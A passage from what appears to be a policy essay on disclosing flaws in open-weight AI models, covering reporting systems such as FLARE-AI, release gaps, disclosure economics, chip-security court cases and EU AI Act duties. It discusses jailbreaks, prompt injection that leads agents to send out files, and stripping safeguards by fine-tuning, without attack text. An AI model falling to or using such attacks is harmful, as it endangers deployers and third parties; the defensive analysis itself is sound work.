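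Makers of derivative models have to redo their own changes before they can pass on a repair. By early September, Hugging Face had counted three fine-tuned versions of GLM-5.3 and 37 quantizations, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller computers. Someone who made a quantization can compress the repaired weights in the same way, but someone who fine-tuned the model has to repeat the training. The finder should also check older models. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from later training, so the flaw might be in both.

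Deployers can often protect themselves without new weights, for example by not letting an agent send files. But the finder may not know who they are, because companies don't always say which model is inside a product. Private users are even harder to find.

| Recipient | What it can do | Can the finder identify it? | How can the finder reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Retrain the model, publish new weights, protect its own service | Yes | Sometimes a security contact, sometimes only a general address or a public forum |
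| Hosting platform | Warn new downloaders or remove the model | Yes | Through the platform's staff, or publicly on the model's page |
| Commercial host | Filter requests, replace the weights, notify customers | Usually | Through its security or support contact, if it has one |
| Maker of a derivative model | Alter the repaired weights in the same way and publish them | If the maker declared which model it came from | Usually only on the derivative's page |
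| Deployer | Limit the agent's permissions, add a filter, change models | Only if it says which model it uses | Through its security contact, if it has one |
| Private user | Install new weights or change models | No | Only through a public notice |

If the flaw were a jailbreak, fewer of these recipients would be worth telling. Z.AI could train its next model to resist the jailbreak, and hosts could block it on their services. Deployers whose customers might misuse their products would also want to know. But a notice would do little to protect private users, and some would use the jailbreak. The finder could still privately tell Z.AI and a few large hosts, a group small enough to keep the secret for a while.

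Telling the developer about a vulnerability doesn't guarantee that even its next model will be safer. Struppek and colleagues found that a jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek's next model, although the jailbreak was already public when the company released that model.

### Why nobody has a list of users

The developer of a closed-weight model can email its customers because they have accounts. A downloaded model doesn't send anything back to its developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the inability to monitor a model's use among the properties that distinguish open-weight models.

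Hugging Face recorded 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in about the first nine days after the weights came out. The number of users could be higher or lower, because one company may download the same files many times for different servers, while another downloads them once and copies them to every computer it owns. Someone may also get the weights from a friend or a different platform. The download count shows how widely the model has spread, but Z.AI can't use it to contact users.

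A developer could collect contact details before allowing a download, as Meta has done for Llama models. Tse and colleagues include controlled downloads for approved users among the alternatives to unrestricted release. The list would leave out everyone who got a copy from somebody else, and people planning misuse could give false names. It would still help with the file-stealing flaw in the example, because honest users have a reason to give a working address. But some people choose open weights for privacy, and registration would deter them.

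Software developers have a similar problem with libraries, which are pieces of code that other programs use. The developers of FreeType, a font library, don't know every phone, printer and game that contains it. When they announce a flaw, they rely on the companies that make these products to recognise the name and version number. Larger companies increasingly keep a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a product, and use scanning tools to compare it with newly published flaws. The public notice works because its readers can check whether it applies to them.

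Users of a derivative model often can't find this out, because its name and hash may both differ from the original's. Four things would make tracing possible:

- Makers of derivatives would have to record which model they started from, and which version. Hugging Face's model pages already show such a family tree, but it can include only the derivatives whose origins the platform knows.
- Investigators would need a way to identify the others. Tse and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's parent from its weights, and watermarks that survive some modification. They also describe a project to map public repositories into a searchable atlas of related models. A determined person can defeat the first two methods, but most people who compress or adapt a model have no reason to try.
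- Each notice would have to include a test that users can run on their own copy, because fine-tuning may have removed the flaw or made it worse. For some flaws the test would reveal the attack, so the finder might have to give it only to hosts and makers of popular derivatives.
- Deployers would have to record which model each of their products contains, including models inside products they bought from someone else.

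These measures would mainly help people who want their model fixed. Someone who removes a model's safeguards for misuse and releases the result under a new name won't record where it came from. Tse and colleagues note that people with little skill can then download the unsafe version. Tracing could still help a platform find and remove such copies.

For now, the researcher who found the flaw in GLM-5.3 could tell Z.AI, Hugging Face and the main hosts privately, but would then have to publish something to reach most deployers. Large deployers might hear about the flaw from their hosts, but a company running the weights on its own servers has no host to notify it.

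### FLARE-AI

Even the private part of this plan could mean writing to a dozen organisations. Shayne Longpre, who later worked on FLARE-AI, was lead author of a 2025 paper that proposed a solution, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper argued that developers can't find all the flaws in their own models. It recommended that finders write reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, and that developers accept reports of many kinds of flaw and offer finders a safe harbour. It also called for a system to pass reports to everyone affected, since one flaw often exists in several companies' models.

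FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that system. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four of these belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and accept reports only about those companies' own products. The other eight, which include CERT/CC and several databases of AI incidents, cover any AI system. The researchers found that:

- only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports;
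- nine have a way for reports to become public;
- eight coordinate with other organisations;
- the forms have between seven and 53 fields, and ask for different information about the same kind of flaw.

Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to. Whoever receives a report about an open-weight model needs to know this immediately. If the details are already public, there is no point in keeping them from hosts and deployers while the developer works on new weights.

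The survey covered prominent systems and didn't include a form from Meta, Mistral or any Chinese developer, although some of these companies do have reporting channels. A finder with a report about GLM-5.3 could have used the eight general systems. Most of those collect information about AI failures and don't arrange repairs, though CERT/CC does arrange them.

Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC. Developers complained that reports often named only the model, when developers also needed to know its version and how the finder had accessed it. (For an open-weight model, this would include which copy of the weights the finder used, who had altered it and what software was running it.) Finders wanted short forms, while recipients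 wanted detailed ones.

Besides the opening questions about harm and malicious use, the resulting form has a question about whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The flaw in the example hasn't caused harm yet, but an attacker could use it, so the form would show the questions for a vulnerability.

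Next the researcher would name GLM-5.3 and describe the attack, its effects and how to reproduce it. A report can have up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw. The researcher can download the file and send it personally, or choose from a list of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases and have FLARE-AI deliver the report by email or directly into the recipients' systems. FLARE-AI can also convert the report into the format CERT/CC uses.

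FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally. This avoids the main danger of the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed, where one theft could expose many jailbreaks. But without a central office, the finder has to check that the recipients have agreed on an embargo and remind any developer that doesn't answer. Alternatively, the finder can include CERT/CC among the recipients and hope it takes the case.

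Finders also need to choose recipients carefully. Several possible recipients are public databases, which are suitable for reporting a harmful incident that is already widely known, but not for sharing a working jailbreak. Sending a jailbreak to 20 developers also increases the chance of a leak.

FLARE-AI should help when one flaw affects models from several companies. It is less useful for the later stages of the chain, because its reports go mostly to developers and coordinators. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. Their consultation included one person from Hugging Face and one from Meta but nobody from a Chinese developer, and they acknowledge that they spoke mainly to North American and European organisations. The absence of Chinese developers is a serious gap, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight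 models. The researchers haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Fixing flaws before the weights are public

A report about an open-weight model is most useful before the weights are published. Several developers now offer a model as a service first and publish the weights days or weeks later, as Z.AI did. A developer who receives a report in that period has to repair the model, not just filter its own service, because the filter won't come with the weights. Callahan (2026) made this point in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’* when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

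Moonshot launched K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop exploits. Moonshot could still act on this serious weakness before releasing the weights, but fixing it would probably have meant delaying the release, because four days is very little time to retrain such a large model and test the result. Moonshot published the weights on July 27 as planned.

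Z.AI was more cautious with GLM-5.3. On August 14 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to the model card, these abilities developed faster than Z.AI expected, although Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model on such tasks. In a test with a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 exploited 105 of 869 vulnerabilities, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.AI spent the two weeks evaluating the model's safety with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and published the weights on August 28.

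Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that Z.AI was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first Chinese developer to publicly give safety as the reason for delaying open weights (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia AI works with Z.AI, but the delay is still progress.

The effect of the delay is harder to determine. Z.AI published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 helped find in 269 software projects, but these flaws are in other people's software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals in Cybersecurity* (2026) names two universities and several Chinese security firms that had already helped find the vulnerabilities by the time of the announcement. Z.AI also said that it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while still allowing defensive tests. The model card doesn't list any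 flaws that the partners found in GLM-5.3 itself, or any changes Z.AI made as a result.

Z.AI could publish a second ledger for its own model without revealing any attacks. Even a count of the flaws testers reported, sorted by type and by whether Z.AI fixed them before release, would help deployers decide which precautions to take. For example, a company that knew the model was still vulnerable to prompt injection could restrict its agents from the first day.

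Moonshot's next release had a similar gap between the model's launch and the release of its weights. When Willison tried the model on its launch day, October 23, it was available only as a service (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot promised the weights by November 4 in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and TechNode reported on November 5 that they were on Hugging Face (*Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It isn't publicly known whether anyone reported a flaw before the weights came out, or whether Moonshot fixed one. FAR.AI's success in jailbreaking the model suggests that it had plenty of flaws to find.

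The best-documented safety work on K3.1 Pro was the filtering of its training material before launch. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. This is a modest reduction, and K3.1 Pro still did better than K3. One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so leaving out the material could limit what the model learned next but not erase what K3 had already learned.

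| Model | Launch or announcement | Weights public | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 27 | 11 days |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | August 28 | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | By November 5 | About 12 days |

These gaps are about as long as the two-week maximum embargo on the linux-distros list, where members usually have a fix already. They are much shorter than the 90 days that Project Zero still gives software makers to write one. Two weeks may be enough to find a serious flaw, but it is often too short to repair one. The finder needs some of that time to discover the flaw and the developer needs some to reproduce it, which may leave less than a week for retraining and new tests.

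A developer could instead make the release depend on the results. It might promise to publish the weights once it had fixed each severe flaw reported by a certain date, or had explained publicly why it couldn't. The framework by Tse and colleagues gives some support to this approach, because it recommends suspending a release if the model proves too dangerous and repeating the relevant tests after any important change. However, researchers and companies would wait longer for the model, and the developer may lose users to competitors that release sooner. The developer would also need to decide quickly which reports were severe, or a stream of trivial ones could delay the release indefinitely.

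OpenAI did much of its testing of gpt-oss before releasing the weights in August 2025. According to Zhang, OpenAI found that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and concluded that the release could add some new biological capabilities. It released the weights anyway, partly because other open-weight models did about as well.

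OpenAI also held a public red-teaming challenge for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, with $500,000 in prizes for people who found new flaws. It planned to publish a report and a set of tests based on the findings its judges confirmed. This was sensible for an open-weight model because deployers could run the tests on their own copies and other developers could use them on future models, but the challenge started after the weights were public.

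If OpenAI had held the challenge on a hosted copy of the model before releasing the weights, it could have put repairs into the original weights. But participants would have missed some flaws, because they couldn't have freely fine-tuned a hosted model or examined its internal calculations. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend giving auditors full access to the weights before release. The auditors would have to keep the files secure, because a leak would end the developer's chance to repair them.

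## When does publishing a flaw that cannot be fixed do more good than harm?

Someone who reports a flaw to a software maker usually sets a date for publishing it, after which the maker's customers are in more danger. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of how such a deadline affects the maker. In this model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep the flaw secret, and the maker then decides when to release a patch. Patching faster costs the maker more but leaves customers exposed for less time. Because the maker bears only part of its customers' losses, it tends to take longer than would be best for everyone.

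In a simplified version, the maker chooses the patch date t that minimises C(t) + λL(t, T). C is the cost of having the patch ready by t. L is the customers' total loss, which also depends on the publication date T, and λ is the share, between 0 and 1, of that loss that the maker bears.

Suppose the maker saves $50,000 in engineering costs by delaying a patch one more day. While the flaw is secret, customers lose $100,000 a day and the maker bears a fifth of that, $20,000. The maker therefore waits, even though the delay costs more in total than it saves. Once the flaw is published, customers lose $1 million a day and the maker's share rises to $200,000, so it would rather pay to have the patch ready by then.

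A disclosure deadline puts much less pressure on a developer when the flaw is in weights that people have already downloaded. Publication still increases losses from the flaw, but the developer can't reduce them by working faster. The developer probably also bears a smaller share of those losses, because it may earn nothing from people who run the weights themselves. Publicity didn't get DeepSeek to fix a jailbreak that was already public for its old model, and the jailbreak still worked on the new one.

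A deadline can still push a developer to protect its own hosted service or train its next model differently. A deadline can also make sense when users have another way to protect themselves. Arora and colleagues found that the coordinator should keep a flaw secret for less time when customers can use a workaround before there is a patch. A company that can stop its AI agent from sending files has such a workaround.

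If the finder has promised never to publish, the threat of publication no longer presses the developer to fix the flaw, whatever kind of model it is in. Schneier, in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, summarises a talk in which Kendra Albert complained that legal agreements silence researchers while leaving companies free not to fix the flaws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties have this weakness because their confidentiality terms are open-ended, though both companies have other reasons to fix what finders report.

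### Who can use the information?

If publication can't speed up a fix, its value depends mostly on who can use the information. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing AI research that people might misuse helps attackers or defenders more. When OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, both the company and its critics defended their positions with ideas from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those ideas fitted AI.

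Publishing a flaw helps attackers only if they can use it and wouldn't have learned of it anyway. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply a method but not to discover it. For a jailbreak, this zone includes people with almost no skill, since they only have to paste a prompt. It excludes people who can fine-tune an open-weight model, because they can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak.

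The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard that solution is to distribute. The table applies the main factors to two flaws in an open-weight model.

| Factor | Jailbreak | Prompt injection against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the method anyway? | Those who can fine-tune don't need it | They can look for it on their own copy of the model |
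| Can attackers use it easily? | Yes, often by copying text | Yes, if they can get text in front of an agent |
| Do defenders learn something they can act on? | Developers and hosts do, but potential victims mostly don't | Deployers learn that their agents are at risk |
| Is there a remedy? | Not for downloaded copies | Partly, by limiting the agent or installing new weights |
| Who has to apply it? | Hosts, and developers of later models | Every deployer separately |

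Shevlane and Dafoe compare software with products that are harder to repair. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The problem can be worse in biology, where some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so explaining how to make one does little for defence.

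Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. This is a good argument for caution about misuse flaws, but it is weaker for prompt injection, where a company can change what its agent is allowed to do. Shevlane and Dafoe also considered only security, and accepted that other benefits of open research could outweigh the harm.

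A finder should not publish a flaw just because another researcher will soon publish it anyway, though this is a common excuse. The finder should ask what the whole field ought to do. But if attackers are likely to discover the flaw by themselves, that is a reason to publish, because no agreement among researchers would prevent it.

### How soon would attackers find the flaw anyway?

Researchers have tried to measure how often software vulnerabilities are rediscovered, with different results. The think tank RAND studied a stockpile of secret vulnerabilities, using data from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, RAND estimated that outsiders had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. On these figures, someone who found a vulnerability and kept it secret for a year would usually still be the only one who knew about it.

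Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7%, among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the records of several widely used products. They counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same flaw. Rates ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Google's Android system, with the Firefox browser at 14%. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. An early version of the study gave rates about three points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it included duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically.

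The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. RAND started with a secret collection of flaws, while Herr and colleagues counted reports about popular products that many people search for bugs. Neither could count flaws that attackers had found and kept to themselves. The blogger hboeck objects to RAND's figure on these grounds, arguing that nobody can know how many flaws in a stockpile others have found without knowing everything they know. The true rates were therefore probably higher than both estimates, and they are probably higher still now that AI finds bugs, as the Linux kernel's security team has noticed.

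These percentages for software bugs are hard to apply to jailbreaks because two people seldom need to write the same prompt. Many different prompts can get the same forbidden answer, and an attacker needs only one. The difficulty of finding any working jailbreak is therefore a better guide to how long secrecy protects people. Keeping a jailbreak secret protects people for longer on Claude Fable 5, which FAR.AI found hard to jailbreak, than on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it found easy.

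*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* comes to a related conclusion about software. It models a game between software makers, their users and a hacker, in which disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker can easily search for new flaws. If searching is hard, publishing a flaw gives the hacker something valuable. By this reasoning, finders should be most careful about publishing jailbreaks of the best-protected models, which at present are mostly closed.

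### A worked example

An invented example shows how fixes and rediscovery interact over 365 days. On day 0, a finder privately reports a flaw to the developer. The flaw causes harm h a day when the attack method is widely known among attackers and every copy is exposed. While the method is private, the harm is 0.1h a day, because a few attackers may already have it. If nobody publishes the method, rediscovery makes it widely known among attackers on day 60. The finder can publish the full details at once, on day 30 or never.

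The closed misuse flaw is a jailbreak that the developer fixes on day 30, after which 1% of the harm remains. The open misuse flaw is a jailbreak of an open-weight model, which nobody can fix in the downloaded copies. The open third-party attack flaw is a prompt injection that new weights fix. The developer releases the new weights on day 30, and 60% of users install them if the finder publishes the flaw, but only 10% if the finder doesn't.

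| Flaw | Publish at once | Publish on day 30 | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed misuse | 30 + 335 × 0.01 = 33.4h | 30 × 0.1 + 335 × 0.01 = 6.4h | 30 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 305 × 0.01 = 6.1h |
| Open misuse | 365 × 1 = 365h | 30 × 0.1 + 335 × 1 = 338h | 60 × 0.1 + 305 × 1 = 311h |
| Open third-party attack | 30 + 335 × 0.4 = 164h | 30 × 0.1 + 335 × 0.4 = 137h | 30 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 305 × 0.9 = 280h |

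The value of h can differ between flaws, so the figures are comparable only within a row. For the closed misuse flaw, waiting for the fix prevents most of the harm, and after that it hardly matters whether the finder publishes. Ordinary coordinated disclosure works best in this situation.

With the open misuse flaw, each day of secrecy prevents 0.9h of harm until attackers find the method, and nothing happens on day 30 to make publication safer. Silence is best, but it prevents only 15% of the harm that immediate publication would cause. But for the open third-party attack flaw, silence causes about twice as much harm as publishing on day 30 because most users never install the cure.

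These results depend heavily on when attackers find the method. The next table shows the harm from publishing on day 30 and from never publishing, for different discovery dates. The harm from publishing at once is the same for every date.

| Attackers find the method | Closed misuse | Open misuse | Open third-party attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On day 7 | 27.1h or 27.1h | 359h or 359h | 158h or 325h |
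| On day 60 | 6.4h or 6.1h | 338h or 311h | 137h or 280h |
| On day 180 | 6.4h or 5.0h | 338h or 203h | 137h or 183h |
| Not within the year | 6.4h or 3.3h | 338h or 36.5h | 137h or 33.2h |

If attackers would find the open jailbreak within a week, keeping it secret achieves nothing. If they wouldn't find it within the year, publishing on day 30 causes nine times as much harm as keeping it secret. For the prompt injection, publishing on day 30 is better than secrecy unless attackers would need more than about 237 days to find the flaw themselves.

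Publication also helps only if enough users hear about it. In the original example, publishing on day 30 would do more harm than silence unless it raised the share of users who install the new weights from 10% to more than about 17%. That increase should be easy to achieve for a model whose users follow security news, but it may be unachievable for an obscure derivative, whose users often don't know which original model it came from.

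Some deployers can act before new weights exist. If 60% of them restricted their agents as soon as the finder published, publishing at once would cause 365h × 0.4 = 146h of harm. Waiting until day 30 would still be slightly better if attackers needed 60 days to find the flaw themselves, but publishing at once would be better if they needed fewer than 20. A very short embargo, or none, can therefore make sense for a flaw that is easy to find and easy to work around.

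### What the example leaves out

The harm h should include only what the flaw adds to an attacker's other options. If most dangerous users can already get an open-weight model without safeguards, the open jailbreak's 365h may be small in absolute terms, and the choice between publishing and silence matters less. But the example covers one model at a time. If the jailbreak also works on closed models, publishing it before their developers have a fix adds harm that the table doesn't count.

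The example also leaves out defences outside the model. Once a model is known to exploit a certain kind of software flaw, the makers of that software can look for the flaw and patch it, even if the model itself cannot be fixed. This could justify publication. In the open misuse case, publishing on day 30 would be better than staying silent if it led to defences that prevented just over 8% of the harm from then on, or about 15% if the defences weren't ready until day 180. But if attackers wouldn't otherwise have found the method during the year, the defences would have to work immediately and prevent 90% of the harm.

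Publication may also make later models safer, because other developers can test for the flaw and customers can avoid developers who ignore reports. These benefits could last much longer than a year, but they are hard to estimate, and a finder who wants credit has a reason to overestimate them.

### Two court cases

Courts in the Netherlands and England have faced a similar choice over products that were hard to fix. The Dutch case concerned the MIFARE Classic, a wireless chip made by NXP. Public transport cards in the Netherlands and London used it, as did passes for some government buildings.

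In March 2008, researchers at Radboud University led by Bart Jacobs showed that the chip was insecure. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says it immediately told the Dutch government and NXP in confidence, while the researchers held back the details and planned to publish in October. The university sent NXP the article in June. The Dutch trade publication Computable reports that the university also offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but NXP didn't take up the offer. Instead, NXP asked a court to ban the article.

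On July 18 the court in Arnhem refused to block publication. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the judge held that only a convincingly demonstrated, pressing social need could justify restricting the researchers' freedom of expression. The judge also thought that informing the public would help people protect themselves against the risk. Silicon Semiconductor quotes the court's view that any damage to NXP came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings". NXP responded that some customers would need months to change their systems and others years, leaving many still exposed when the article appeared.

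The English case concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys. The car starts only if it detects the right chip. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, describe three attacks that recover the chip's secret key, after which a thief can imitate it and start the car:

- One attack exploits the design of the encryption, and only a complete redesign would prevent it.
- Another rewrites parts of the secret key and takes about 30 minutes. Owners can prevent it by locking the chip's memory with a suitable radio device.
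- The remaining attack exploits weak keys that some carmakers had chosen. Carmakers can prevent it by choosing random ones.

The researchers told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012 and planned to publish the following August. Volkswagen, which had put the chip in millions of cars, learned of the paper on May 23, 2013, and sued. On June 25 the High Court in London temporarily banned publication. The dispute was over the chip's secret encryption algorithm, which the researchers had extracted from a commercial program for making car keys. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that the judge doubted whether the program's makers had obtained the algorithm legitimately, and thought that Volkswagen or the algorithm's owner would probably win at trial. The judge acknowledged the value of academic free speech but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars",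 Communications of the ACM reports.

Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson criticised the decision in an article that barnoldlaw (2013) quotes. They pointed out that researchers typically allowed makers six weeks for software flaws and six months for hardware, and that the researchers in this case had allowed nine months. They also thought the judge had misunderstood responsible disclosure by leaving out the fixed publication date, which gives the maker a reason to act. Arora and colleagues describe the same incentive, but its effect is limited when the product is already in millions of cars and fixing it requires a new design.

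Outsiders could also already obtain the secret algorithm. The program containing it cost €1,000, and the court heard that a laboratory could extract the algorithm from the chip for about €50,000. Bitdefender reported that, according to the researchers, the program had been online since 2009. The police had told the researchers about unexplained car thefts, and suspected that thieves were using special diagnostic devices. Some thieves may therefore already have had a similar method, though a published paper could have helped others.

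The ban also delayed useful advice. Carolina and Paterson note that the weak keys and insecure key updates weren't at issue in court, but the researchers withdrew the whole paper. Verdult's talk at the conference in August 2013 left out the technical core. The full paper came out only in 2015, after the researchers agreed with Volkswagen to remove one sentence about a component of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). Until then, owners who could have locked their chips had no published instructions for doing so. Verdult and colleagues acknowledge that the manufacturer did take some measures against the two simpler attacks.

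A few transport operators and building managers could replace the MIFARE cards, though slowly, whereas millions of car owners would have needed new hardware. That difference could justify treating the two products somewhat differently. But in both cases the people at risk owned or used the product and wanted it to be secure. The argument for publishing a jailbreak of an open-weight model is weaker than in either case, because the people harmed may have no connection with the model, and those who misuse the model don't want it fixed.

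Legal threats also do harm even when they never reach court. Lawfare points out that defenders lose time when a researcher hesitates to report a flaw because of the personal risk, and that this time matters more now that AI has sped up the discovery of flaws.

### How much to publish

A finder can choose whether to reveal that a flaw exists, how severe it is, or how to reproduce it, and each of these helps different people. Some publications reveal even less. During the ban, Verdult and colleagues published a cryptographic hash of their Megamos paper, which would later prove they had written it by then. The hash didn't help thieves, but it also didn't tell car owners how to protect themselves.

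A notice that a flaw exists is more useful if it names the affected versions and explains what users can do. For prompt injection, a deployer needs to know that its agent is at risk and which permissions to remove, but usually doesn't need the malicious text. In the worked example, a notice on day 30 that left out the method would reduce the harm from 137h to about 126h, if as many users installed the new weights and attackers still needed until day 60 to work out the attack. If attackers needed until day 180, the harm would fall to 83h. Withholding the method therefore helps most when the attack is hard to work out.

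A notice can also give attackers a clue. If it led them to the method on day 45 instead of day 60, the harm would be about 132h, still less than under full publication. For the open jailbreak, the same clue would raise the harm from 311h under complete silence to about 325h. A finder would need some other benefit to justify that increase, such as warning governments or the makers of outside defences, and could often warn them privately instead.

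Knowing how severe a flaw is helps people decide how urgently to act. The finder of a jailbreak could withhold the prompt but publish the kinds of harmful task it makes possible, how often it works and how much skill it requires, perhaps using a scale like Anthropic's. Buyers could then compare models, and governments could see that a developer had left a serious flaw unfixed. Readers couldn't reproduce the result without the prompt, so they would have to trust the finder or an independent tester who had checked it.

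A convincing demonstration can sometimes prompt a manufacturer to act, even if the full details stay private. ITPro's *The curious case of Volkswagen's fight with the car hacking scientists* gives the example of Barnaby Jack, who showed at a conference how an attacker could make an insulin pump deliver a fatal dose, but didn't release the full details. At least one manufacturer reportedly reviewed its security as a result. Withholding details may work less well for an open-weight model, since outsiders can download it and search for the attack as often as they like.

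Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing several forms of publication, from a general insight to code and easy-to-use tools. They suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and publish those first, or share some material only with other researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model could publish a filter that detects malicious text and give the working attack only to those who host the model and the makers of popular derivatives. But people who study the filter may learn how to avoid it, and other researchers may work out the withheld details of the attack.

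## What does the law require, and does it treat open and closed models differently?

The law gives finders little direction on what to publish. Reporting duties fall mostly on developers, and in Europe and the United States they usually begin only after a flaw has hurt someone or an attacker has used it. The jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 wouldn't have triggered any of the European or American reporting duties described below. China's rules are the main exception, because they cover vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited.

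### The EU's AI Act

The amended AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including developers based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline*, 2026). It therefore covers Z.AI and Moonshot as well as Anthropic.

The EU AI Act relaxes some duties for models under free and open-source licences. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, developers of general-purpose models under these licences don't have to write technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. Part of that documentation would have told companies building on the model about its limitations, so the exemption may leave deployers knowing less about its flaws.

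Many open-weight models don't qualify for the open-source exemption. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that the licence must give everyone all four rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Meta's restrictions on Llama would probably disqualify it. Z.AI's requirement that very large companies pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 as a service might disqualify that model too. The developer also must not monetise the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

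The exemptions do not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds (European Commission, 2025). A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights used for each token times the number of training tokens. A model that uses 50 billion weights for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

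Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
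- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act only requires developers to report "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily, sets deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They have ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. After the first report, they must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Developers that don't sign still have to report, but must show in some other way that they are complying.

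None of these deadlines depends on whether the weights are open. But the developer of an open-weight model is less likely to learn about an incident, because it can't see what people do with their copies. The code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to let users and third parties report incidents to them. The code also counts the theft of weights as a serious breach, which is relevant only while the weights are secret.

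Signatories might have to tell the AI Office about a jailbreak that nobody has used, even though it is not a serious incident. Before releasing a model, they submit a report explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have good reason to think something has materially undermined that explanation, and the code gives near misses as an example. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well require an update, though the developer makes the initial judgement. This is the closest the EU's AI rules come to requiring disclosure of a flaw that has harmed nobody.

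People who alter a model rarely take on these duties. According to CADE's summary of the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model may become its provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Fine-tuning attacks like those of O'Brien and colleagues use so little computation that they will almost never reach that threshold.

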